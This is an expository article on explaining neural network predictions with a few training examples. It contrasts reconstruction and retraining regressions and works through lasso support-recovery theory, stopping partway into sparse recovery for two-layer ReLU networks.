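# Sparse-recovery guarantees and the explanation of neural network predictions by a few training examples

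## What it means for a few training examples to explain a prediction

Training data attribution means tracing a model's output back to the examples it learned from. One of its uses is to explain predictions by example. Suppose a neural network has learned to sort photographs into ten classes from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. It labels a new photograph as a ship, and someone offers ten of the training images as the explanation. *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples* (Iwata and Yoshikawa, 2021) presents rows of ten CIFAR-10 images as explanations of this kind. The ten images may well show similar ships on similar water, but what would make it true that they explain the label?

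*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls judging training examples by eye subjective and often unreliable, because the visual similarity of two images is an imperfect guide to how much one affects a model's behaviour on the other. A claim that a few images explain a prediction therefore needs a measurable quantity to support it. Two families of methods get that quantity from a linear regression with one coefficient per training example, and keep the list of examples short by forcing most coefficients to zero. The standard tool for this is the lasso, and statisticians have proved theorems about when it selects the right variables. Those theorems could provide a guarantee for these explanations, but whether they do depends on what the regression measures.

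### The lasso

A linear regression predicts a response by giving each of several variables a coefficient and adding up the results. The design matrix X holds the inputs, with one row per measurement and one column per candidate variable. The responses form a list y and the coefficients a list w. Ordinary least squares picks the w with the smallest squared error. It almost always gives every variable some nonzero coefficient, and when there are more variables than measurements, infinitely many choices of w can fit equally well. The lasso adds a penalty and minimises

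½‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term is half the sum of squared errors, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and λ is a positive number that controls how strongly large coefficients are penalized. The penalty makes many of the estimated coefficients exactly zero. The support is the set of variables whose true coefficients are not zero, and k is its size. Support recovery means selecting exactly that set, which is a stricter requirement than predicting well.

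Four measurements on three variables are enough to see the effect.

| Measurement | A | B | C | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2.8 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3.0 |

The response is three times A plus small errors, so the support is A alone and k is 1. Least squares gives coefficients of 3.0, 0.15 and 0.05. The lasso with λ = 0.8 gives 2.8, 0 and 0, which recovers the support but shrinks the coefficient of A. The three columns are orthogonal (every pair has a dot product of zero), so the lasso can compute each coefficient separately. When columns are similar, the lasso can select the wrong ones, and the irrepresentable condition limits how similar they can be for the lasso to recover the support.

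### Two regressions with the same columns

In both of the regressions that matter for explanation, a column stands for a training example. Nearly everything else differs.

The reconstruction regression approximates the outputs of a trained network. The layers before the last one turn an input x into a list of numbers f(x), its features. Iwata and Yoshikawa approximate the network's score for a class by a weighted sum, over training examples, of the dot product between the features of x and those of the example, which measures their similarity. A positive weight means that resembling this training example raises the probability of the class. Representer weights are one formula for such coefficients. Iwata and Yoshikawa fit class probabilities and penalise the expected number of nonzero weights. If they instead used squared error and penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, the problem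 would be a lasso.

The retraining regression estimates how a network's output changes when the training data change. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a new network on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set and recorded its margin on a given photograph, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They did this for 300,000 random halves. Then, for each photograph separately, they used a lasso to predict the margin from which images were in each half. They call the fitted predictor a datamodel. The table above can be read as a small example of this regression, with +1 marking an image in the training subset and −1 an image left out. The output is then about 3 with image A and about −3 without it.

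| | Reconstruction regression | Retraining regression |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Trained once, then left alone | Trained again for every row |
| Row | An input to the network | A random subset of the training set |
| Column | A training example | A training example |
| Entry | Similarity of the input to the example | 1 if the subset contains the example, 0 if not |
| Response | The network's output on that input | The retrained network's output on the photograph in question |
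| Coefficient | The example's weight in the rebuilt output | The change in output that goes with the example's presence |

The retraining regression uses the membership matrix as its design matrix, and every row concerns the photograph whose prediction is being explained. In a reconstruction regression, that photograph is at most one row among many, and a single selection of examples is used for all inputs.

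There is no reason to expect the two sets of coefficients to agree. For example, *Prototype Language Models* (2026) presents an attribution method for a fixed model and notes that full retraining can also change the internal representations the method relies on. If a training image with a large weight in a reconstruction has near-duplicates, removing it and retraining may change almost nothing, because the near-duplicates would take over its role. An image that looks nothing like the photograph may still have helped to shape the features.

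### Faithful to what?

According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. Its scores must predict the effects of the interventions to within that tolerance. The two regressions specify these differently, so "faithful" means something different for each.

A reconstruction is faithful if it matches the network's outputs. Iwata and Yoshikawa count an explanation as faithful on an input if the rebuilt output and the network's own output have the same top class, and they report the fraction of test inputs on which this happens. This is a fairly weak test, since two sets of scores can have the same top class and differ in every other respect. It also involves no change to the training data, so a reconstruction could match the network perfectly without showing whether the network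 would still predict the same label if it were trained without the ten images.

A retraining regression is faithful if it predicts what retraining does. But two training runs on the same data produce different networks, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the expected squared error of any prediction into the squared difference between the prediction and the average output over training runs, and the variance of the output from run to run. No attribution to data can reduce that variance. The usual retraining regressions therefore describe what a training procedure does on average, and Ilyas and colleagues state that datamodels are for studying classes of models, not specific ones. Someone who wants to know why a particular network predicted "ship" gets an answer about the average of many networks. Ilyas and Engstrom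 make the answer apply to a single network by fixing the random choices, so that only the data vary between runs.

### Necessary sets and sufficient sets

Retraining can test whether a set of ten training images is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. The set is necessary if removing it from the training data changes the prediction, and sufficient if training on it alone preserves the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both terms precisely for the input features of a single prediction. A sufficient set of features keeps the output within ε of the original when the other features vary at random, and removing a necessary set brings the output within ε of an uninformed baseline. Work on training examples usually uses a weaker condition for necessity, which is that the label flips. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), for example, counts a proposed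 subset as correct only if removing it and retraining flips the decision.

Removing ten training images will seldom change the predicted label on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues estimated, for 300 test photographs, the smallest group of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify the photograph on average. For about half of the photographs the group had 250 images or fewer, and for a fifth it had fewer than 40. These sizes are mostly upper bounds, so smaller groups may exist. Removing ten images can still reduce the margin without changing the label, so a claim that training images are necessary should specify whether they are necessary for the label or for the size of the margin.

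Sufficiency, by contrast, can be too easy to satisfy. A network trained only on ten pictures of ships will classify every image as a ship, so those ten pictures preserve the label of a ship photograph without explaining it. A serious test has to keep some examples of the other classes or check more than one photograph.

A set of training examples can also be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four groups of training data that succeeds only if it is trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. Groups 1 and 3 together are sufficient but not necessary, since groups 2 and 4 can replace them. Groups 1 and 2 together are necessary, since the model fails without both, but they are not sufficient because the model also needs group 3 or 4.

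### When effects add up

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the output after training on all the data minus the output after training without that example. In the four-group model, every group has a leave-one-out effect of zero because its partner is enough to produce the same output. But removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail.

Additivity is the assumption that the effect of removing a group equals the sum of its members' separate effects. Any difference between the group's effect and that sum is the interaction. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) state the assumption explicitly and use it to turn attribution into a linear system, with the membership matrix on one side and the measured effects of removing subsets on the other. Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods assume additivity. The assumption removes the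 need to search for the most influential group. There are roughly 10⁴⁰ ways to choose ten images from 50,000, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that when effects are additive, the most influential set of a given size consists of the examples with the highest individual scores.

The shortcut can fail badly when effects are not additive. Suppose someone trains the four-group model on many random subsets, including each group with probability 1/2, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the results. Every group gets a coefficient of 3/8, so the regression predicts a loss of 3/4 both from removing groups 1 and 2 and from removing groups 1 and 3, but the true losses are 1 and 0. A regression can also attribute an interaction to a variable that isn't involved in it. In the table of four measurements, column C is the product of columns A and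 B, so an interaction between A and B would have shown up as a coefficient on C.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, is the usual measure of how well additive scores predict the results of retraining. An evaluator draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and trains a network on each. For a given test example, the predicted output for a subset is the sum of the scores of the training examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the networks' actual outputs, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained networks are enough to estimate it.

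Scores in this field are often low. Dagli and colleagues report an LDS of 0.167 for a language model with 1.38 billion parameters, the highest among the methods they compared at that size. The square of an ordinary (Pearson) correlation is the share of the variance that a straight-line prediction accounts for. At a Pearson correlation of 0.17, that share is about 3%. A rank correlation can be read in roughly the same way. If predictions and outputs jointly follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a Pearson correlation r corresponds to a Spearman correlation of (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which turns 0.17 into 0.16. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the Pearson and Spearman versions of the LDS in 220 settings and found differences of at most about 0.02.

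Some of the missing variance may come from training noise rather than errors in the scores. Vary and colleagues show that if the noise variance is λ times the variance due to the data (a different λ from the lasso's), and R retrained networks are averaged per subset, the noise lowers the Pearson correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/R). The median λ was 3.43 for the CIFAR-10 networks they studied. With one network per subset, a true correlation of 0.36 would then appear as 0.17.

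### Four checks

Anyone who chooses ten images, or judges ten that someone else chose, needs to check four things. The first is whether the regression's columns differ enough for the lasso to tell them apart. In a reconstruction regression, the data and the network determine the columns, so near-duplicate images produce near-duplicate columns. In a retraining regression, the experimenter draws the subsets at random, so even two identical images have different membership records.

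*LMD3* (2024) describes the belief that a model's behaviour comes from specific training examples as a hypothesis, and identifies its critical implicit assumption, that the responsible set is small compared with the whole corpus. A short list from the lasso is not evidence of this sparsity, because a large enough penalty λ produces a short list from any data.

Additivity needs its own check wherever the claim is about retraining, for the reasons that the four-group model makes plain.

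The last check is to test the chosen set directly. A good LDS cannot replace this test, because the LDS evaluates the scores of all 50,000 images on random subsets, and a random half of the training set leaves out all ten chosen images only about once in 1,024 draws. Evidence from language models suggests that the most influential examples can be a poor choice. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients (the directions in which training on them would push the model's parameters) could reproduce the gradient of the output being explained. When they took the ten most influential examples according to either of two gradient-based estimators, the squared error was more than a hundred times that of a guess of zero. For ten random examples, it was less than twice that of a guess of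 zero. Part of this gap arises because they required the weights to be non-negative and sum to one; with free weights, no selection could do worse than a guess of zero. They treat a selection's ability to reproduce the gradient as necessary for a faithful explanation, but not sufficient.

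## When the lasso selects the right variables

We can derive exactly how different the columns must be for the lasso to tell them apart with a few lines of calculus. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named this requirement the irrepresentable condition and proved that it is almost necessary and sufficient for selecting the right variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann independently reached a similar condition the same year while studying Gaussian graphical models (networks that show which of many Gaussian variables depend directly on each other).

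Assume that the responses follow y = Xw + ε, where w holds the true coefficients, k of which are nonzero, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in each measurement. X has n rows, one per measurement, and p columns. Each column has squared length n, as any column of +1s and −1s does, so the dot product of two columns divided by n is the cosine of the angle between them. For columns that average zero, the cosine is also the correlation.

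### Deriving the irrepresentable condition

Let ŵ be the lasso's estimate and r = y − Xŵ the residuals. A small change δ in the coefficient of column xⱼ changes the error term ½‖y − Xw‖² by about −δ·xⱼᵀr, where xⱼᵀr is the dot product of the column and the residuals. The same change moves the penalty up or down by λ|δ|, and if the coefficient was zero the penalty can only go up. At the minimum no small change lowers the total, which gives two optimality conditions:

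- xⱼᵀr = λ·sign(ŵⱼ) for every column with a nonzero coefficient
- |xⱼᵀr| ≤ λ for every column with a zero coefficient

In the earlier example, λ is 0.8 and the dot products for columns A, B and C are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Column A therefore meets its condition with equality, and the lasso excludes B and C.

Suppose there is no noise. Let Xₛ hold the k relevant columns, wₛ their true coefficients, and z the signs of those coefficients (+1 or −1). If the lasso selects exactly these columns with the right signs, four steps follow.

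1. The residuals are r = Xₛ(wₛ − ŵₛ), because irrelevant columns contribute nothing to the response or to the fit.
2. The condition for nonzero coefficients becomes XₛᵀXₛ(wₛ − ŵₛ) = λz, so the lasso shifts the true coefficients by wₛ − ŵₛ = λ(XₛᵀXₛ)⁻¹z.
3. Putting this back into step 1 gives r = λXₛ(XₛᵀXₛ)⁻¹z.
4. Every irrelevant column must satisfy |xⱼᵀr| ≤ λ. The λ cancels, which leaves

|xⱼᵀXₛ(XₛᵀXₛ)⁻¹z| ≤ 1 for every irrelevant column xⱼ

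This is the irrepresentable condition. Zhao and Yu's weak version requires the left side to be strictly below 1, and their strong version requires it to be at most 1 − η for some margin η > 0.

We can compute the left side by regressing the irrelevant column on the relevant ones with ordinary least squares, multiplying each resulting coefficient by the sign of the matching true coefficient, and adding the products. The absolute value of this sum must stay below 1.

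The signed sum also explains why an irrelevant column enters when the condition fails. The penalty shrinks the true coefficients, so part of each relevant column's contribution remains in the residuals. An irrelevant column that resembles several relevant columns can make up for all of these remainders together. If its signed sum is 1.2, a coefficient of 0.01 on this column changes the fit nearly as much as coefficients totalling 0.012 on the relevant columns, and it adds less to the penalty. Changing λ cannot prevent this, because λ cancels in step 4, and neither can more data if the correlations stay the same.

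### Two relevant variables and one imitator

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are relevant and uncorrelated, and x₃ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Regressing x₃ on x₁ and x₂ gives a coefficient of 0.6 for each. Such an x₃ can exist because x₁ and x₂ together explain 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 of its variance, which leaves a residual variance of 0.28.

If the true coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the signed sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the condition fails. If they are 1 and −1, the signed sum is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the condition holds with the largest possible margin. Solving the optimality conditions without noise gives the lasso's estimates for the three variables:

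| λ/n | True coefficients 1, 1, 0 | True coefficients 1, −1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.07 | 0.9, −0.9, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.36 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.2, −0.2, 0 |

When the two true coefficients have the same sign, the lasso selects x₃ at every penalty that leaves any coefficient nonzero. From λ/n = 0.7 upwards it selects no other variable, because the response resembles x₃ more than it resembles x₁ or x₂. When the signs are opposite, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ to the resemblance between x₃ and the response cancel, and the lasso never selects x₃. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 noisy measurements, correlations of 2/3, and true coefficients of 2 and 3. The lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it as they relaxed the penalty. When they changed the 2 to −2, a suitable penalty excluded it.

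When there are many relevant variables, even small correlations with an irrelevant variable can lead the lasso to select it. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) analyses k uncorrelated relevant variables with positive coefficients and one irrelevant variable that has the same correlation with each of them. With high probability, the lasso includes the irrelevant variable once that correlation exceeds 1/k. For k = 50, this threshold is 0.02, while the largest possible correlation is about 0.14.

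### Adding noise

Noise adds a random amount to every dot product and every estimate, so exact selection needs some slack. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, proved a theorem for fixed designs, meaning that the columns are given and only the noise is random. For Gaussian noise, standard tail bounds give it the following form. Let G = XₛᵀXₛ/n be the matrix of cosines between relevant columns, c > 0 its smallest eigenvalue, and ‖G⁻¹‖∞ the largest sum of absolute entries in any row of its inverse. Choose any t > 0 and suppose that:

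1. **The irrepresentable condition holds with a margin.** Every irrelevant column's signed sum is at most 1 − η in absolute value.
2. **The penalty is above the noise.** λ ≥ (σ√n/η)·(√(2 log(p − k)) + t).
3. **The true coefficients are large enough.** Each nonzero one exceeds (λ/n)·‖G⁻¹‖∞ + (σ/√(cn))·(√(2 log k) + t) in absolute value.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t²/2), the lasso selects exactly the true support and gets every sign right. (Logarithms are natural.)

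The penalty requirement comes from the irrelevant columns. Noise changes each one's dot product with the residuals by an amount with standard deviation at most σ√n. The largest of these p − k changes is about σ√n·√(2 log(p − k)), and the margin allows a change of only ηλ. The smallest true coefficient must exceed the shrinkage, which is the term with λ, plus the noise in the estimates. A thin margin therefore requires a larger penalty, which sets more of the small true coefficients to zero.

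The first two requirements are enough to ensure that every variable the lasso selects is relevant, though it may miss some relevant ones. *Hierarchically Regularized Deep Forecasting* (2021) restates Wainwright's theorem with the same division of requirements and a penalty of at least (2σ/η)·√(2n log p).

Suppose there are 50,000 columns, 50 relevant ones that are orthogonal to each other, 10,000 measurements and a margin of 0.5. With t = 3, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 95%. The penalty λ/n must then be at least 0.15σ, and every true coefficient must exceed about 0.21σ. Every method needs some minimum coefficient size, because, as Javanmard and Montanari point out, coefficients much smaller than σ/√n, here 0.01σ, are impossible to distinguish reliably from noise even when all columns are orthogonal. Under approximate sparsity, the third requirement fails because many coefficients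 are small but not zero. The theorem also assumes that the response is linear in the columns.

The margin matters for more than the proof. If even one irrelevant column has a signed sum above 1, the lasso succeeds only when the noise pushes that column's dot product back towards zero. Gaussian noise is equally likely to push in either direction, so for any penalty chosen in advance the probability of success is at most 1/2. Zhao and Yu proved, for a fixed number of variables, that if the condition keeps failing as the data grow, the probability of success does not approach 1, even with the best penalty chosen after seeing the data.

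In their simulations, success depended closely on the margin. They generated 100 designs with 100 measurements, 32 variables and 5 relevant ones, drew the noise 1,000 times for each design, and checked whether any penalty gave the right signs. Some penalty nearly always did when the margin was above 0.2, and almost never did when the signed sum exceeded 1 by more than 0.3. They also drew correlation matrices at random to see how often the condition holds. When an eighth of the variables were relevant, it held for all of the matrices with 8 variables, 43% of those with 128 and 19.5% of those with 256. When a quarter of 256 variables were relevant, it held for none of 1,000 matrices.

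The condition is hard to check on real data because it depends on the true support and its signs, which are usually unknown. Using the set that the lasso selected in place of the true support makes the check nearly circular. Javanmard and Montanari show that without noise, and with a small enough penalty, the selected set always has signed sums of at most 1, whether or not it is the true support. In the equal-sign example above, the lasso selects all three variables, so no column remains that could fail the check. A meaningful check requires a candidate set from another source, or a bound that covers every possible set of k columns.

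### Bounds that cover every support

Mutual coherence gives such a bound. It is the largest absolute cosine μ between two different columns. If the true support has k columns, each irrelevant column has k cosines of at most μ with them, and the inverse in the irrepresentable condition can magnify their total by a factor of at most 1/(1 − (k − 1)μ). The signed sum therefore cannot exceed kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ), which is below 1 exactly when

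μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Constraints and Conditions*, note that computing the coherence takes time proportional to np² and that it gives very conservative bounds. The limit on coherence is 1/3 for 2 relevant columns, 0.053 for 10, and 0.010 for 50. One pair of near-duplicate columns anywhere in the design is enough to exceed the limit.

Zhao and Yu show that this limit is the best possible for a condition that uses only the size of the largest correlation. If the relevant columns all have positive coefficients and every correlation among them and with one irrelevant column is −1/(2k − 1), the signed sum reaches −1. But the lasso can still select the right variables in many designs that violate the limit. For example, if all pairs of columns have the same positive correlation ρ, the signed sum is at most kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is below 1 for every ρ < 1. With 10 relevant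 columns and correlations of 0.5, this bound is 0.91.

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, studied the noiseless problem and found a condition between these two. His exact recovery condition uses the same regression of an irrelevant column on the relevant ones, but requires the absolute values of the coefficients to sum to less than 1. This is equivalent to requiring the irrepresentable condition for every sign pattern. In the example with correlations of 0.6, the sum is 1.2 for either choice of signs, so Tropp's condition fails even where the lasso succeeds.

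When the condition holds, the sparsest exact representation of the response is unique. Basis pursuit, the noiseless version of the lasso, finds the columns and coefficients of this representation by minimising ‖w‖₁ among all exact fits. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, also finds them by repeatedly adding the column most similar to the current residuals and then refitting.

Tropp also refined coherence so that a few similar pairs of columns weaken the guarantee less. His cumulative coherence μ₁(m) is the largest total of absolute cosines between one column and m others, and the exact recovery condition holds whenever μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. In one of his examples, the cosine between columns i and j is β^|i−j|, so only nearby columns are similar. With β = 0.15, ordinary coherence guarantees recovery of at most 3 columns. Cumulative coherence guarantees recovery of any number of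 columns, because μ₁(m) never exceeds 0.36 and the sum therefore stays below 1 for every k.

### How many measurements are enough

With few measurements, unrelated columns can look alike by chance. In *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2009) simulated 50 measurements of up to 10,000 independent Gaussian variables. They concluded that when variables far outnumber measurements, even a couple of unrelated variables can approximate any given one well.

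Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, calculated how many measurements make these accidents harmless when the entries of the design are independent Gaussian numbers. The argument goes through the length of the residuals. An irrelevant column is independent of the residuals left by a fit on the relevant columns, so its dot product with them is Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to their length. For large n, the squared length is about λ²k/n from shrinkage plus σ²n from noise. The largest of the p − k dot products is about √(2 log(p − k)) times the length, and it has to stay below λ. Solving for n gives

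n > 2·(k + (nσ/λ)²)·log(p − k)

Noise increases the number of observations needed, as extra relevant variables would. If the true coefficients are large compared with the noise, the penalty can safely be large enough to make the noise term negligible, and the threshold is then about 2k log(p − k) observations. Wainwright proved that, as the problem grows, the probability of recovering the support tends to 1 above this threshold if the penalty and the true coefficients are suitable, and to 0 below it whatever the penalty. In his simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted threshold.

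For p = 50,000 and k = 50, the threshold is 2 × 50 × 10.82, or about 1,080 measurements. (The 2006 version of the formula adds k + 1, which makes it about 1,130.) If the coefficients are so small that λ/n can be only 0.1σ, the noise counts as 100 extra variables and the threshold rises to about 3,250. Correlated columns also raise it. For Gaussian columns that satisfy the irrepresentable condition with margin η, Wainwright's guarantee needs at least 1/η² times as many measurements, so a margin of 0.5 multiplies the number by at least four.

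The threshold also shows how much the coherence condition overstates the number of measurements needed. *Variable Selection in High Dimensions with Random Designs and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2011) puts the coherence of an independent Gaussian design at around √(2 log p/n). For 50 relevant columns, the condition requires a coherence below 1/99, which would take more than 210,000 measurements. Most of this gap arises because the condition guarantees success for every possible support and every combination of signs. Javanmard and Montanari summarise a result by Candès and Plan that allows a coherence of order 1/log p but guarantees success only with high probability when the signs are random.

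### Predicting, estimating and selecting

All of these results are about recovering the support. Wainwright distinguishes this aim from prediction, which succeeds if the fitted values Xŵ are close to Xw, and from estimation, which succeeds if ŵ is close to w. The claim that a short list consists of the right training examples depends on support recovery, but a good match to a network's outputs is evidence only of prediction.

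Prediction can succeed under any correlations at all. Since ŵ minimises the lasso's objective, its total cannot be higher than that of the true w. Writing this out and cancelling the common terms gives

½‖X(ŵ − w)‖² ≤ εᵀX(ŵ − w) + λ‖w‖₁ − λ‖ŵ‖₁

If λ is at least as large as the dot product of the noise with every column, the noise term is at most λ‖ŵ‖₁ + λ‖w‖₁. Adding up and dividing by n/2 leaves

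‖X(ŵ − w)‖²/n ≤ 4λ‖w‖₁/n

With Gaussian noise, a λ slightly above σ√(2n log p) is enough, so the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Statisticians call this the slow rate. The derivation does not restrict the columns, which may even be exact duplicates.

Without noise, the prediction error satisfies a stronger bound. ½‖X(ŵ − w)‖² is at most λ‖w‖₁, so lowering the penalty brings the fit as close as desired. In the equal-sign example, the lasso with λ/n = 0.1 leaves only about 1% of the response's variance unexplained, yet it selects a variable whose true coefficient is zero. Similarly, if some weighting of the training examples exactly reproduces a fixed network's outputs, a lasso fitted to those outputs can match them almost perfectly and still select the wrong examples.

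Estimation needs a condition on the columns, though a milder one than selection. If two columns are identical, shifting weight from one to the other changes ŵ but not the fit, so no amount of data reveals the individual coefficients. The restricted eigenvalue condition excludes this. It requires a constant φ² > 0 such that

‖Xd‖²/n ≥ φ²‖dₛ‖²

for every error d = ŵ − w that the lasso could plausibly make. Here dₛ is the part of the error on the relevant columns, and "plausibly" means that the absolute errors on the irrelevant columns add up to at most three times those on the relevant ones. Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov used conditions of this kind in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, and Javanmard and Montanari give the resulting bound on the squared estimation error as a constant times σ²k log p/n. Prediction improves as well. Van de Geer and Müller (2012), in *Quasi-Likelihood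 and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, state a bound that covers both kinds of error under the compatibility condition, a slightly weaker relative of the restricted eigenvalue condition. Their prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The restricted isometry property is more demanding. It requires every small group of columns to be almost orthogonal, so that ‖Xu‖²/n lies between (1 − δ)‖u‖² and (1 + δ)‖u‖² for every u with at most a given number of nonzero entries. Gauraha and Parui cite a result that, for noiseless data, basis pursuit recovers every w with k nonzero coefficients if the property holds for groups of 2k columns with δ < 1/3. With noise, the property is used to bound estimation error but does not guarantee that the lasso's nonzero coefficients are the right ones.

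| Condition | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Penalty above the noise, any columns | Prediction at the slow rate |
| Restricted eigenvalue condition | Prediction at the faster rate and accurate coefficients |
| Restricted isometry property | Exact recovery without noise; accurate coefficients with noise |
| Tropp's exact recovery condition | Exact recovery without noise, whatever the signs |
| Irrepresentable condition with a margin | No false inclusions with noise; the exact support if the true coefficients are large enough |
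| Coherence below 1/(2k − 1) | Tropp's condition, and so the irrepresentable condition, for every support of size k |

According to van de Geer and Müller, the irrepresentable condition implies the compatibility condition, so a design that permits correct selection also permits good prediction and estimation. The converse fails in the example with correlations of 0.6. The smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix there is 0.15, so the restricted eigenvalue condition holds and the estimates converge to the true coefficients, but the lasso selects the wrong set of variables at every penalty when the nonzero coefficients have the same sign.

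### Remedies

*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) shows that, with high probability, the lasso still selects all the important variables when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided that small groups of columns are not close to linearly dependent. It also selects a limited number of other variables, but their coefficients are very small. This suggests running the lasso and then discarding the small coefficients, which is called thresholding. In the equal-sign example with λ/n = 0.1, the estimates are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, so any cutoff between 0.07 and 0.86 leaves the right pair.

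Javanmard and Montanari remove the shrinkage by refitting the selected columns with ordinary least squares, then keep the k largest coefficients. In their example with one irrelevant variable, this method works with correlations up to nearly 1/√k instead of 1/k. Thresholding still requires columns that allow accurate estimation and true coefficients clearly larger in magnitude than the estimation error. Someone must also choose a cutoff or a value of k.

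The adaptive lasso instead divides each column's penalty by the size of an initial estimate of its coefficient, so coefficients with larger initial estimates shrink less. The three estimates above multiply the penalty by 1.17 on the relevant columns and by 14 on the irrelevant one. With the ordinary lasso, the irrepresentable condition required 1.2 to be less than 1. It now requires 0.6 × 1.17 + 0.6 × 1.17 = 1.4 to be less than 14, so it holds easily.

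*Adaptive Lasso, Transfer Lasso, and Beyond* (Takada and Fujisawa, 2023) describes the adaptive lasso as consistent for variable selection as the number of measurements grows. Javanmard and Montanari caution that the original guarantee is for a fixed number of variables. *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling* (2009) proves a similar result for more variables than measurements, but still requires the relevant columns to be far from linearly dependent and the true coefficients to exceed a minimum size. A poor initial estimate can also cause a relevant column to be penalised so heavily that it is dropped from the model.

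Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, runs the lasso on many random halves of the measurements and keeps the variables selected in a large share of the runs. If each run selects q of the p variables on average and the required share is π, the expected number of false selections is at most q²/((2π − 1)p). For 50,000 variables, 50 selections per run and a required share of 90%, this bound is about 0.06.

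The bound assumes that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to enter, but an imitator is more likely to enter than the others. In the equal-sign example with plenty of data and λ/n = 0.1, the lasso selects x₃ in practically every half of the data, because the correlation that causes the false selection is present in every half. Stability selection therefore doesn't remove x₃, since it protects against false selections that arise from accidents of sampling.

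If two different sets of k columns of the design matrix can produce the same responses, as happens when a relevant column has an exact duplicate, no method can determine from those responses which set is the true one.

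## Recovery theorems for neural networks and what they recover

Researchers have also proved sparse-recovery theorems for neural networks. In most of them, the training examples are the rows of the design matrix and the columns stand for neurons, input variables or weights, so extra training examples make recovery easier. In a regression that selects training examples, the examples are the columns, and each extra one is another column that the lasso could select by mistake.

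The theorems on neurons, inputs and weights assume that a small network, called the planted network, generated the responses. They give conditions under which training recovers that network.

### Recovering neurons

A two-layer ReLU network computes f(x) = Σ vᵢ(uᵢᵀx)₊, where (a)₊ = max(a, 0). Each term is a neuron with input weights uᵢ and one output weight vᵢ. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) builds on earlier work that rewrites this training problem as a convex one, whose local minima are all global. The conversion takes four steps.

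1. Let X hold the n training examples as rows and the d input variables as columns. For one neuron, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example that activates the neuron (uᵀx ≥ 0) and a 0 for each of the others. The neuron's outputs on the training set are then DXu, which is linear in u as long as D stays the same.
2. A finite training set allows only finitely many activation patterns D₁, …, Dₚ, so we can list them all.
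3. Merge the two kinds of weight into w = uv. Doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged, and the smallest value of ½(‖u‖² + v²) over all such rescalings is ‖u‖·|v| = ‖w‖. Weight decay therefore acts as a penalty on the length of w, not on its square.
4. Fitting the responses exactly with the least weight decay now means minimising Σ‖wⱼ‖ subject to ΣDⱼXwⱼ = y.

The result is a group lasso, which sets whole blocks of coefficients to zero. Each block DⱼX corresponds to a possible neuron. The exact version also requires each wⱼ to agree with its activation pattern, but Wang and colleagues first analyse a relaxed version that drops this requirement.

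The neural isometry condition, which has the same form as the irrepresentable condition, guarantees that the planted neurons are the unique solution. Let B hold the blocks of the planted neurons side by side, and let ŵ stack their input weights, with each neuron's weights scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the sign of its output weight.

| | Lasso | Two-layer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Selects | Columns | Blocks of columns, one per neuron |
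| Condition | \|xⱼᵀXₛ(XₛᵀXₛ)⁻¹z\| < 1 | ‖(DⱼX)ᵀB(BᵀB)⁻¹ŵ‖ < 1 |
| Must hold for | Every irrelevant column | Every activation pattern outside the planted ones |

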